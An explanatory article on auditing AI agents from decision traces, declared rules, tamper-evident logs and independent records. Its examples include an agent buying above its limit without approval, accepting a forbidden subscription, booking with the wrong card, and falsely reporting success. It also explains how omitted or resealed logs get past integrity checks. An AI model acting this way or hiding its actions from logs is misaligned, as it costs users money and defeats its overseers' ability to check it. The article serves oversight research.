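# Auditing AI agents after the fact: decision traces, declared alignment and behavioural drift

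## What an after-the-fact audit of an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. In an after-the-fact audit, a person or a program compares a record of what an agent did, after its actions have taken effect, with a written statement of what the agent may do. Such audits are needed largely because one task can involve hundreds of small decisions (which page to open, which result to trust, whether to ask before paying), and nobody watches most of them as they happen.

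### Agents, harnesses and logs

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a coffee grinder. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as a search of one shop's catalogue for grinders. The harness runs the search and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next tool call. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop that runs until the agent judges the task finished or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A loop may end after a few calls or run to thousands of steps, sometimes with several sub-agents working at once. A session is one continuous run, from the first instruction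 to the end.

The log is the record of a session, and the harness usually writes it. A full log covers the agent's starting instructions and tools, each pass through the loop, and the final result. Instructions can come from the task, the harness and the model's provider, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. The record of the loop often includes reasoning, because many models write out a chain of thought before they act. This text often shows signs of intent before the agent's actions do, though auditors still have to judge how far to believe it.

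*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, also calls the harness a "scaffold" and the log a "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory". It points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. The same is true of an audit, so if a company moves a model into a new harness with different tools, the old logs become a poor guide to what the agent will do next.

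### Why the final answer is not enough

An agent's last message can be false. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes with "Your flight has been booked". Someone has to check the airline's database to find out whether the reservation exists.

Checking the database shows whether the booking exists, but not how the agent reached that result. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fixes a bug may have understood the fault or copied the repair from the project's stored history. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same output as one that never considered it. A pass-or-fail test also gives the same failing score to a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the project.

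Such cases do occur. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs agents through many standard tests, used automated log analysis and found agents that had booked a flight with the wrong credit card. It also found that on failed tasks in two of the tests, AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, agents violated one of the test's own instructions in their final answer more than 60% of the time. That rate applies only to failed tasks, not to agents' work in general. Kirgis and colleagues collected their examples by reading hundreds of public logs closely and then checking the patterns against reports from safety organisations. This method is good for establishing that a kind of failure occurs, but poor for establishing how often.

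Logs can also show that a low score reflects flaws in the test rather than the agent, which the score alone would not reveal. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They measured performance by whether an agent succeeded at the same task in all five attempts, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the test to understate it by nearly 50%.

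Anthropic advises people who design tests to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. This is a sound objection to audits that require a fixed sequence of steps, but a weaker one to audits that check only whether the agent stayed within stated limits, since those leave the route open. In Anthropic's example, the model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but in Anthropic's view it had found a better solution for the user. An auditor working for the airline might well call the same session a failure. An auditor cannot settle that disagreement from the log, because it depends on whom the agent was there to serve, which somebody has to write down beforehand.

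### A declaration, a record and a comparison

An audit therefore needs a declaration, a record and a comparison. The declaration is a written statement of whom the agent serves, what it may do, what it must never do and when it must ask a human. The record is the log, or a tidier version of it that lists each decision with its inputs and stated reason. In the comparison, a program, a second language model or a person checks the record against the declaration and reaches a verdict. Without a declaration, an auditor can establish what happened but not whether the agent had permission to do it. If there is no usable record, the auditor has only the agent's final message and whatever traces its actions left elsewhere.

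The Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP) includes all three. Its declaration is a machine-readable file called an Alignment Card, its record is a structured entry for each traced decision, and a software library compares the two, either one entry at a time or across a series. AAP is published by Mnemom, a San Francisco company whose own profile page lists one employee. On its introductory page for the project, *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, Mnemom calls it "a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol" and warns that an agent can produce perfect traces while acting against the interests of the person it serves. PyPI's *recent updates for agent-alignment-protocol* (2026), the release feed of the main public index of Python packages, lists a first version on 1 February 2026 and eleven more by 27 February, ending with 0.5.0. A parallel JavaScript package had reached 0.6.2 by May 2026, although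 the description Mnemom ships with it still gives the version as "0.1.1 (Draft)". There is little evidence of use. The developer, alexgarden (2026), announced AAP on the technology forum Hacker News in *Trust Protocols for Anthropic/OpenAI/Gemini*, which drew 40 points and 33 comments. In March 2026 Mnemom's page on the code-hosting site GitHub showed six stars for the project, a rough count of interested users. None of this shows that any outside organisation relies on AAP. Mnemom lists international standards that it considers AAP to support, but the mapping is its own. AAP is a small open-source project, not a standard, and it is useful as an illustration because its parts are few and public.

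### The shopping agent

The card that Mnemom publishes as a sample belongs to a shopping assistant, and a slightly altered version of it makes a convenient running example. The shopping agent works for one user under these rules:

- It may search, compare, recommend and buy.
- It must ask the user before any purchase above 100 dollars.
- It must never share the user's credentials, such as passwords.
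- It must never take out a subscription.

The example adds buying to the actions permitted by Mnemom's published card. The card permits only searching, comparing and recommending, yet it already has a rule that sends purchases above 100 to a human. With buying permitted, that rule applies to something the agent is allowed to do. The example also sets the currency to dollars, which the published card doesn't specify.

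In one session of the coffee grinder example, the agent finds a grinder for 140 dollars, asks the user, receives a yes and buys it. In another, it buys the same grinder at the same price without asking. Both sessions end with the same message, charge and parcel, so the user might never notice a difference, but the second session clearly breaches the card. In a third session, the agent buys an 80-dollar grinder, which it may do without asking, but also accepts a monthly delivery of beans on the checkout page. The auditor has to judge each decision separately, because a single verdict on that session would not show that the purchase was acceptable and the subscription was not.

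An auditor first asks whether a decision kept to the agent's declaration, and can answer that from a single session if the log is good enough. The second question is whether the agent's behaviour has changed over time, which can only be answered by comparing many sessions. Suppose that in January the shopping agent checked with its user before about half of its purchases under 100 dollars, although the card did not require it, and that by June it hardly ever checks. All these purchases comply with the card, so an auditor who asked only the first question would pass them and miss that the agent now acts on its own much more often. A lasting change of this kind, measured against a fixed reference period, is called drift.

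Drift is harder to establish than a breach because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run even when the agent has not changed. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of test attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). So a shopping agent that asked its user on Monday but not on Tuesday, in much the same circumstances, may not have changed at all. Drift and breaches also require different evidence. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the aim is to find dangerous actions, such as a coding agent deleting a database, a small number of confirmed incidents may be all an analyst needs. Such actions are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so the analyst should worry mainly about missing one. A claim about drift is a claim about rates, which a steady stream of false alarms can distort as much as missed cases can.

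### Audit, testing and live blocking

An audit is the last of three points at which someone can check an agent. Before release, developers test the agent on tasks they create themselves. For the shopping agent, they might build an imitation shop, stock it with a 140-dollar grinder and run the purchase many times to see how often the agent asks. These tests put no real user at risk, and developers can repeat them after every change to the software. According to Anthropic, however, the tests create false confidence when they do not match real use. An imitation shop contains only the traps its builders thought of, which may not include the checkout page with the bean subscription.

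Live blocking happens during real use, after the agent decides on an action but before the action takes effect. The harness, or a program attached to it, inspects a proposed tool call and can refuse to pass it on. Of the three methods, only live blocking can stop a deployed agent from making a particular harmful purchase. However, the check has to finish while the agent waits, it can use only what has happened so far, and a mistaken refusal interrupts legitimate work.

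An audit examines real sessions, as live blocking does, but the auditor doesn't have to decide while the agent is acting. The auditor can read a session to its end, look up whether the charge went through and compare the case with a thousand others. By then, though, any money the agent wrongly spent has already gone. Anthropic says that with production monitoring, its term for tracking agents in live use, problems reach users before the developer knows about them, and there is often no agreed right answer to grade against. People reading transcripts catch subtle faults that automated checks miss, but the reading takes a lot of time and its coverage is uneven. Anthropic recommends using several of these methods together because no single one catches every problem.

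Blocking and auditing differ more in timing than in technique. Checking an action against a list of forbidden actions takes the same two inputs, the action and the list, whether the program runs before the purchase or a week later. Mnemom's software can do both. Its command-line tool routes an agent's traffic through a gateway, and a scheduled program later uses the logs to build a trace of each decision and check it against the card. Mnemom offers three settings for responding to a violation. The default, "observe", only records it. "Nudge" inserts a correction into the agent's next request. "Enforce" blocks the request, unless the model's reply is streamed piece by piece, in which case the tool uses a nudge instead.

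A companion project, the Agent Integrity Protocol (AIP), applies the same card to the model's reasoning between turns. According to the developer's own figures, listed on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, an AIP check takes about 2 seconds and an AAP check arrives 30 to 60 seconds after the fact. If the figures are right, the AAP check would often come too late to stop the shopping agent's order but soon enough to cancel it.

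However, moving a check earlier can change what its verdict means. In his launch post, alexgarden describes a customer-support agent whose card forbids access to payment data. A customer asks for refunds on three orders, and the agent's reasoning shows it considering a call to the payments system. AIP reports a "boundary violation" and steers the agent back before it acts. Without that step, the agent might have made the call, or it might have remembered the rule and passed the request to a human, as the card allows. An auditor reading the finished session would know which it did, and in the second case would have no forbidden action to report.

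Some checks can only be done after the fact. For example, an auditor can tell whether the shopping agent has become less inclined to ask its user only when there are enough sessions to compare. Blocking an action requires control over the harness while the agent is running, whereas an outside auditor needs only the declaration and the log. This makes auditing easier than blocking to hand to someone independent, but it also makes the auditor dependent on what the log contains.

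## What a decision trace records

A full log of one shopping session can be very long. A decision trace is shorter, with one entry per decision and the same fields in every entry, so a program can check thousands of them. Mnemom's published sample entry in the AAP format records a shopping assistant recommending one of two products. Mnemom warns that its traces capture decision points rather than every computation, and that significant reasoning may occur between those points.

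### The fields of an AAP entry

The last column of this table gives whoever is in a position to know the value.

| Field | Value in the sample entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry identifier, card identifier, time | Two codes and 12:30 on 31 January 2026 | The harness |
| Action type and name | "recommend", "product_recommendation" | The harness, if the action is a tool call |
| Action category | "bounded", meaning that the card permits it | A program that compares the action with the card, or the agent |
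| Alternatives considered | Option A, score 0.85; option B, score 0.72, flagged as sponsored | The agent |
| Option selected | A | The agent, or the harness if a tool call follows |
| Stated reasoning | A has the highest score, and B is sponsored | The agent |
| Values applied | "principal_benefit", "transparency" | The agent |
| Escalation evaluated | True | The agent, or a program that applies the card's rules |
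| Escalation required, with reason | False, because the agent only made a recommendation | The agent, or a program that applies the card's rules |

The harness, the software running the agent, passes on every tool call, so it can record each action and its time without the model's help. It cannot observe the model's reasons. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, calls a record "instrumented" if the harness produced it, "declared" if the agent reported it about itself, and "inferred" if a person or another model worked it out afterwards. The survey rates declared records the weakest.

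The list of alternatives is a declared record. Suppose a search returned 40 grinders and the agent's entry names two. The harness's log shows all 40, so an auditor can see that the agent left out 38, but not whether it considered them. The scores are even harder to check, because the sample has no scale or formula for them and a language model can write "0.85" without calculating anything. The stated reasoning may also differ from what produced the choice.

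The "values applied" are labels from the card's list. "Principal_benefit", for example, refers to the interests of the principal, the person the agent serves. The two escalation fields let an auditor distinguish an agent that never checked whether it had to ask from one that checked and found it did not.

The source of an entry also matters. A developer can attach AAP's tracing to a function in the agent's code, so that the software writes an entry whenever the function runs. When an agent's traffic runs through Mnemom's gateway, a separate scheduled program builds the entries later from the logs. The reasoning in such an entry may have been inferred from the session by a program rather than reported by the agent, and the sample entry has no field that would show this.

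### An entry for an 85-dollar purchase

Suppose the shopping agent compares three coffee grinders and buys one for 85 dollars, which it may do without asking. With the same fields as the sample, its entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "tr-grinder-0612",
  "card_id": "ac-shopping-agent",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-12T09:14:07Z",
  "action": {
    "type": "buy",
    "name": "buy",
    "category": "bounded"
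  },
  "decision": {
    "alternatives_considered": [
      {"option_id": "A_85_usd", "score": 0.88, "flags": []},
      {"option_id": "B_79_usd", "score": 0.74, "flags": ["sponsored_content"]},
      {"option_id": "C_140_usd", "score": 0.69, "flags": []}
    ],
    "selected": "A_85_usd",
    "selection_reasoning": "A has the best reviews. B is a sponsored listing. C costs more and would need the user's approval.",
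    "values_applied": ["principal_benefit", "transparency"]
  },
  "escalation": {
    "evaluated": true,
    "required": false,
    "reason": "85 dollars is below the 100-dollar limit."
  }
}
```

An auditor can see from this trace that the agent reported looking at three products, rejecting a sponsored one and checking the spending limit. It also counted the need for approval against grinder C, and the owner might not like that reasoning.

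However, the price has no separate field and appears only in the option names and the free text. The card's rule applies when the "purchase_value" exceeds 100, so a program that reads only the structured fields cannot check the agent's claim that no approval was necessary. If the shop added 18 dollars for delivery, the user paid 103 dollars and the agent should have asked for approval.

### What the entry leaves out

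Suppose the user complains a month later, and the auditor has only this entry and the card. The auditor doesn't know which model made the choice or what instructions it had. The entry would look the same if the provider had replaced the model the week before, or if the developer had added a line to the prompt about favouring quick delivery.

The auditor also can't be sure which rules were in force. The sample card has a field for the version of the protocol but none for the version of the card. If the owner lowered the limit from 100 dollars to 50 the day after the purchase, and the card kept its identifier, an auditor who fetched the card today would wrongly conclude that the purchase had exceeded the limit.

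Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and an old note such as "user dislikes brand C" could have determined the choice. *Memory Projection Records* (2026) proposes a format for recording such notes, in which the software signs a copy of the exact memory text it passes into the model's context. The proposal is a draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but nobody has approved it yet.

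The entry refers to reviews but doesn't include them. The page might have shown an average of 4.8 stars from six buyers or from six thousand. Only the tool's output would show which, and it would also show the delivery charge.

The auditor would need to know what the user saw before agreeing to the 140-dollar grinder. A user who said yes to "Shall I order the grinder you wanted?" has approved less than one who saw the price and the seller. The sample entry shows whether the agent had to ask, but it has no field for the question or the reply.

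Finally, the entry records the decision to buy but not the outcome, and the shop may have declined the card or charged it twice. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a log format with mandatory fields for the outcome, the agent's identity, the class of action and a level of trust. This is also an IETF draft, not a standard, and was written by one person at a small company, CyberSecAI.

A short entry can leave some of this out if it points to records that contain it. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, for example, provides for rebuilding the full context of a single decision on demand. This works only if someone keeps the underlying records.

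### The three surfaces of AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) starts from the running software rather than the decision. Its Python package produces three streams of events, which the paper calls surfaces.

The operational surface covers the agent's own code. The package wraps each public function in a layer that writes one event when the function starts and another when it finishes or fails. The events record the function's name, a summary of its inputs and result, and how long it took. For the grinder, the events might show that a checkout function started at 09:14:05 and finished two seconds later.

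The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the language model: the prompt, the response, the model's name, and any reasoning the package can extract from the response. The package identifies reasoning by markers or named parts such as "plan" or "reflection", so it captures none if the model's provider hides it.

The contextual surface covers traffic with outside systems, including web services, databases and files. The request to the payment service and the service's reply would appear here.

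Every event has a trace identifier, shared by all events in the same run, and a span identifier for the operation. An auditor can use these to see that the payment request took place inside the checkout function, and which model response came before it. The record would also supply several things missing from the AAP entry, including the prompt, the model and at least part of the shop's reply. But AgentTrace's shared fields do not include a card, a permitted action or an escalation, so an auditor could confirm that the agent paid 85 dollars but not whether it was allowed to.

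An auditor should also ask where each stream went. The package saves operational and cognitive events to local files but sends contextual events mainly to a separate monitoring system, with an optional copy to a file. Someone who receives only the files might therefore find the agent's plan to pay but no record of the payment.

AgentTrace is more a design than a tested tool. AlSayyad and colleagues claim that it adds little overhead but report no measurements, and they describe no trial in which someone used the logs to investigate a failure. Wang and colleagues describe the paper as an unrefereed workshop poster.

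### What influenced a decision and what supported it

Even a log with all three surfaces only lists events in order. It shows that the agent read a page and then bought a grinder, but not whether the page influenced the purchase. Wang and colleagues address this with two definitions.

Execution provenance records an agent's whole run as a graph. Its nodes are pieces of content, such as a web page, a memory note or a claim, and events, such as a tool call or a reasoning step. Its links are labelled by type, such as a step using a page, an error triggering a new plan or a review supporting a claim. Evidence tracing is a narrower view of the same graph. It keeps the links that show what supported, contradicted or invalidated a claim or action, or where its content came from, and omits those that show only what caused or used what.

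Suppose the page for the 85-dollar grinder shows a countdown, "Offer ends in 9 minutes", and the agent stops comparing and buys. When someone reruns the session without the countdown, the agent goes on to look at two more shops. The countdown evidently influenced the purchase, so it belongs in the execution provenance. But the agent's stated reason was that this grinder has the best reviews, and the countdown is no evidence for that, so evidence tracing would not link the two. Conversely, a large survey of buyers that ranked this grinder first would support the agent's claim even if the agent never opened it, because support depends only on the content of the survey and the claim.

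The two kinds of link require different work from an auditor. To establish influence, an analyst has to remove or change the suspected cause and run the session again. To establish support, a person or a model has to read both texts and judge whether one justifies the other, using a threshold fixed beforehand. More logging cannot replace either test. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to log each step but nothing finer, and to spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay sessions and on an agreed procedure for judging support. They think an auditor who cannot replay a session can reconstruct what happened but should not claim that one thing caused another.

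Replay is hard to do well for an agent like this one. The shop's pages will have changed by the time of the audit, so the harness must have stored their contents. Because an agent's choices vary from run to run, an analyst would also need many runs both with and without the countdown.

### What PROV and OpenTelemetry supply

Two older standards cover parts of such a record. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a general vocabulary for describing how something came to exist. It has entities (things), activities (things that happen over a period) and agents, which in PROV include people and organisations. In the grinder purchase, the shop's page is an entity, the checkout call is an activity that used it, and the receipt is an entity that the call generated. PROV can also record that one entity is a revision of another, which would suit successive versions of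 an Alignment Card.

PROV records how things came about, but not how their contents relate. Wang and colleagues point out that it therefore has no link for "supports" or "contradicts". Its "used" link also doesn't show that an item influenced a step, since a step may use ten search results and depend on only one of them.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software. It represents a job as a trace made up of spans, which are timed records of single operations and can contain other spans. AgentTrace uses OpenTelemetry for its contextual surface. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model requested, the model that responded, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and the tool the agent called. If two harnesses use the same names, an auditor can search both logs with one program and look in the same field to see which model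 made a choice.

These conventions describe how the software ran, not what the owner permitted. An IETF draft by Sato proposes a family of OpenTelemetry attributes for governance to fill that gap. Oracle's *Open Agent Specification Tracing (Agent Spec Tracing)* defines its own span types, including one that covers a whole model generation. Wang and colleagues regard a common format as an open problem, and the number of separate proposals supports their view. For now, a developer who wants an auditable record has to combine OpenTelemetry for timing and model details, PROV's links for where things came from, and fields like AAP's for permission and escalation. Nobody can check judgements about support against the log, so they need to stay separate from all of these.

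### Detail, cost and privacy

Full logs are expensive to store. If a session makes 200 calls to the model, each with a context of 50,000 tokens, saving every call in full takes around 40 megabytes at about four characters per token. Ten thousand such sessions a day would take 400 gigabytes. Most of that is repeated text, because each call resends much of the same context.

Full logs are also dangerous to keep. They may contain the user's address, past orders and the password the agent typed at the checkout. The card forbids the agent to share credentials, but a harness that copies the password into a log exposes it to everyone who can read the log. Wang and colleagues call for traces to hold less data, and for access controls, encryption and retention limits. Oracle marks certain fields as sensitive and requires special handling for them. OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend leaving out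 the text of prompts and responses unless the operator chooses to include it, which protects users but can leave an auditor with very little to examine.

Developers can also store a hash in place of the content. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and changing one letter produces a completely different code. Nobody can recover a long text from its code. If the trace holds only the hash of the checkout page, and the shop later produces its own copy, the auditor can hash the copy and compare the codes. But a copy with a different advertisement will not match, and if nobody kept the page, the auditor cannot use the hash to find out what the agent saw.

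Hashing alone protects short values poorly. There are only 100,000 possible prices from one cent to 1,000 dollars, and a computer can hash all of them in under a second to find the match. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it, provided somebody keeps that value for the auditor.

The choice between content and hash should therefore depend on who else has the original. The owner already has the Alignment Card and the prompt, so a hash is enough to show which version was in force. The page that the shop displayed at 09:14, and the question that the agent put to its user, may exist nowhere else, so for these an auditor needs the content. Hashes can also reduce the cost of storage, because the harness can save each distinct text once and refer to it by its hash afterwards. (Developers also chain hashes together to reveal later tampering, which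 is a separate use.)

### Legal duties to log and retain

The European Union's AI Act sets the most explicit logging duties, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider (the developer) and the deployer (the user) monitor the system. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. These systems must log the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not require any high-risk system to record the alternatives it considered or its stated reasons.

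Article 19 of the Act requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Mnemom's sample card commits to 90 days, about half that minimum. Mnemom presents its traces and retention field as support for Article 50, but that article is mainly about telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. Sharif does aim his format at the Act's rules on automatic recording and, by his own account, satisfies them.

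None of these logging duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that buys coffee grinders would probably not be high-risk, so its owner would have to decide what to log without guidance from these articles.

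Official guidance elsewhere is broader but less binding. Under China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, operators of large-model services should keep logs of system and user activity. International expert guidance on agents from 2026 includes a principle of auditability, under which authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a session and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own setting and protect the logs from tampering.

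Under the same guidance, the reasoning record should cover plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A developer can easily log the agent's own account of what influenced it, but according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, that account is only a declared record. In the countdown case, the agent might mention only the reviews, and an auditor would discover the countdown's effect only by running the session again without it.

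## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

A trace with all the right fields is of little use if somebody changed it after the session or if the harness never recorded the disputed purchase. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the harness wrote them. Completeness means that the harness wrote an entry for every relevant action. Developers have had good tools for protecting integrity since the 1990s. Completeness is harder to check because the log may show no sign of an action that the harness failed to record.

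### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, the code stored with each entry depends on both the entry's content and the code before it:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || e(i) )
```

Here e(i) is the content of entry i, H is a hash function, and the two bars join two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the harness uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the shopping agent buys the 140-dollar grinder without asking its user, and the harness writes four entries. (The codes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

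| Entry | Content | Inputs to the hash | Stored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for coffee grinders | 0000 and entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Buy grinder C for 140 dollars, no approval | 7c1e and entry 2 | 3a9d |
| 3 | Save the shop's receipt | 3a9d and entry 3 | e052 |
| 4 | Tell the user that the grinder is on its way | e052 and entry 4 | 91b8 |

Later, someone at the company that runs the agent changes "140" to "95" in entry 2. An auditor recomputes the codes from the top. Entry 1 gives 7c1e, as stored, but entry 2 now gives b46f instead of the stored 3a9d, so the check fails. If the same person also replaces the stored 3a9d with b46f, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because the harness used 3a9d to compute entry 3's stored code, e052.

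To hide the change, the culprit also has to recompute every later code. Anyone who can write to the file can do this easily, because the hash function is public and the calculation involves no secret. The resealed chain is consistent even though its contents are false. The file also passes if someone deletes entry 2 and recomputes the codes for entries 3 and 4. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package of that name, points out that an operator could remove a whole day's records this way.

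If a harness never wrote entry 2, it would link the receipt directly to the search without recomputing anything. The auditor would receive a valid chain of three entries.

The harness and the auditor also have to turn each entry into exactly the same bytes, or an unaltered log will fail the check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a strict binary format for this reason. In JSON, the text format of the earlier grinder trace, two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order.

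### Signatures, Merkle trees, timestamps and witnesses

A harness can sign the latest code with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who steals only the file can rebuild the chain but cannot sign it, whereas the operator holds the key and can do both. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) concedes in *NovaFabric* that whoever holds the key to the paper's logging system can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

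A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many entries, two at a time, into a single code called the root. For the four entries above:

```
a    = H( H(e1) || H(e2) )
b    = H( H(e3) || H(e4) )
root = H( a || b )
```

To prove that entry 2 belongs under this root, the operator gives the auditor entry 2, the hash of entry 1 and the value b. The auditor computes a, then the root, and compares it with the root on file. The auditor doesn't see the other three entries, so an operator can prove one disputed purchase to a shop without revealing the user's other orders. The proof needs ten hashes for 1,024 entries and about twenty for a million. The root also exposes a change to the last entry in a batch, which a simple chain can't do because no later entry contains that entry's hash.

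To create a trusted timestamp, an outside authority signs a code and the time it received that code. If the operator had 91b8 stamped on 12 June and reseals the chain in July, the new final code will have no June stamp. However, an operator could prepare two versions in June, have both stamped, and choose between them later.

A witness, meaning a party outside the operator's control, prevents that choice by storing the number of entries and the latest code at regular checkpoints. Once the witness has stored "4 entries, 91b8", the operator cannot present three entries, or four different ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers maintain, as the witness, so that two organisations in a dispute don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. The operator can still change or remove entries written since the last checkpoint. At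 one entry per second and a checkpoint every 100 entries, those entries span up to 100 seconds.

| What happens to the log | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits, deletes or reorders earlier entries and leaves the later codes alone | The hash chain |
| Someone removes the last entry | A Merkle root that the auditor already holds, or a witness's count |
| An intruder without the key reseals the chain | The signature |
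| The operator reseals the chain and signs it again | A missing timestamp, or a mismatch with the witness's copy |
| The operator shows two auditors different histories | A witness that both auditors consult |
| The harness never writes the entry | None of these |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested most of these attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed all ten reorderings, nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the final entry. Adding Merkle roots exposed those two as well. The check detected none of the ten cases of conflicting histories until the roots were on the blockchain, and then it detected all ten. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they are better evidence that the software works than of how often it would catch a real culprit. The researchers did not test for entries that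 the harness never wrote, because the paper explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals.

### Why the audited party's log cannot support its own claim

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works out what missing entries mean for an auditor's verdict. The claims in question say that every action of some kind met a stated policy, for example that the shopping agent had its user's approval for every purchase above 100 dollars in June. Before anyone opens the records, the claim has to specify:

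- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The verdict is then "contradicted", "supported" or "undecidable".

The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records, and that it may omit actions but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a bank or a separate approval service, are outside that party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it never labels a false claim "supported" or a true claim "contradicted".

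The harness could write the same log for two different versions of June. In one, the agent made two purchases above 100 dollars and the user approved both. In the other, it also made a third without approval, which the harness left out. A rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict for both versions. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". The argument applies to any log that the audited party writes, since that party could always have left out a violation. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of that log don't help, because the omitted purchase changes none of the entries they protect.

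Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the bank's records show that the agent paid 140 dollars to a shop, and the approval service's complete log for June contains no approval for the payment. Then the claim is false, even if other records are missing. The approval log has to be complete because the violation is the lack of an approval. If the service lost its records for that hour, the user may have approved the purchase, and the verdict on it is "undecidable". If the agent took out a forbidden subscription, one authenticated record of it would be enough to show that the claim is false.

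Zhao illustrates the difference with invented records of a firm's email agent. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of certain emails before the agent sends them. For one email, the agent's own chat interface logged a confirmation, but the complete log of the separate approval server contains no matching approval, which contradicts the firm's claim. In the same case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so whether the agent's log is complete remains undecidable.

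The logic is valid, but how far it applies in practice depends on the premises. The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous. Without it, the auditor would need an outside record of the purchase before using that purchase to contradict the claim, and supporting the claim would be no easier. A sound rule also has to be right every time. Zhao leaves aside the approach of financial auditors, who work from samples and accept some risk of error. An auditor who picked 200 bank charges at random and found an independent approval for each would have good evidence of compliance, though not proof. That evidence would still come from the bank and the approval service, not from the harness, and the bank's records would cover only purchases that went through that bank.

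A program can do only part of the work of matching records from different parties, and people have to define the rest first, according to *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF. A program can check whether a reference in one record leads to the right entry in another, but it cannot establish from either record alone that the holder of a credential and the agent that acted are the same party. Mih reports a trial in which two independently written implementations agreed on only a minority of the shared test cases.

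### An experiment with 28 falsified runs

Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a preprint in which a hash chain over a coding harness's own log remained valid and so flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the open-source harness aider so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed.

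That result was inevitable, because the chain was built from whatever the harness wrote, true or false. It demonstrates the problem but does not measure how often it occurs. The outside log, called a ledger, is more informative. A separate process recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. A script then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was a fabrication or a rewrite.

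Finding all 28 was the easiest test because the researchers already knew what was false. They also copied other records, made one change to each copy, and had the script read each copy without its original.

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, driven by a DeepSeek model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, driven by GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
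| Two more harnesses, driven by GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the top row makes the script look more accurate than it is. The script needs a list of exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, and the researchers added some of them after reading these records. With only the exceptions they had listed beforehand, the script flagged 37 of the 115 records. The GPT-5.5 rows are better evidence because the researchers finalized all the rules before those runs.

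The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model again and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In the 28 GPT-5.5 runs, SWE-agent's records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 runs were affected. An honest developer can therefore have an incomplete log without knowing it.

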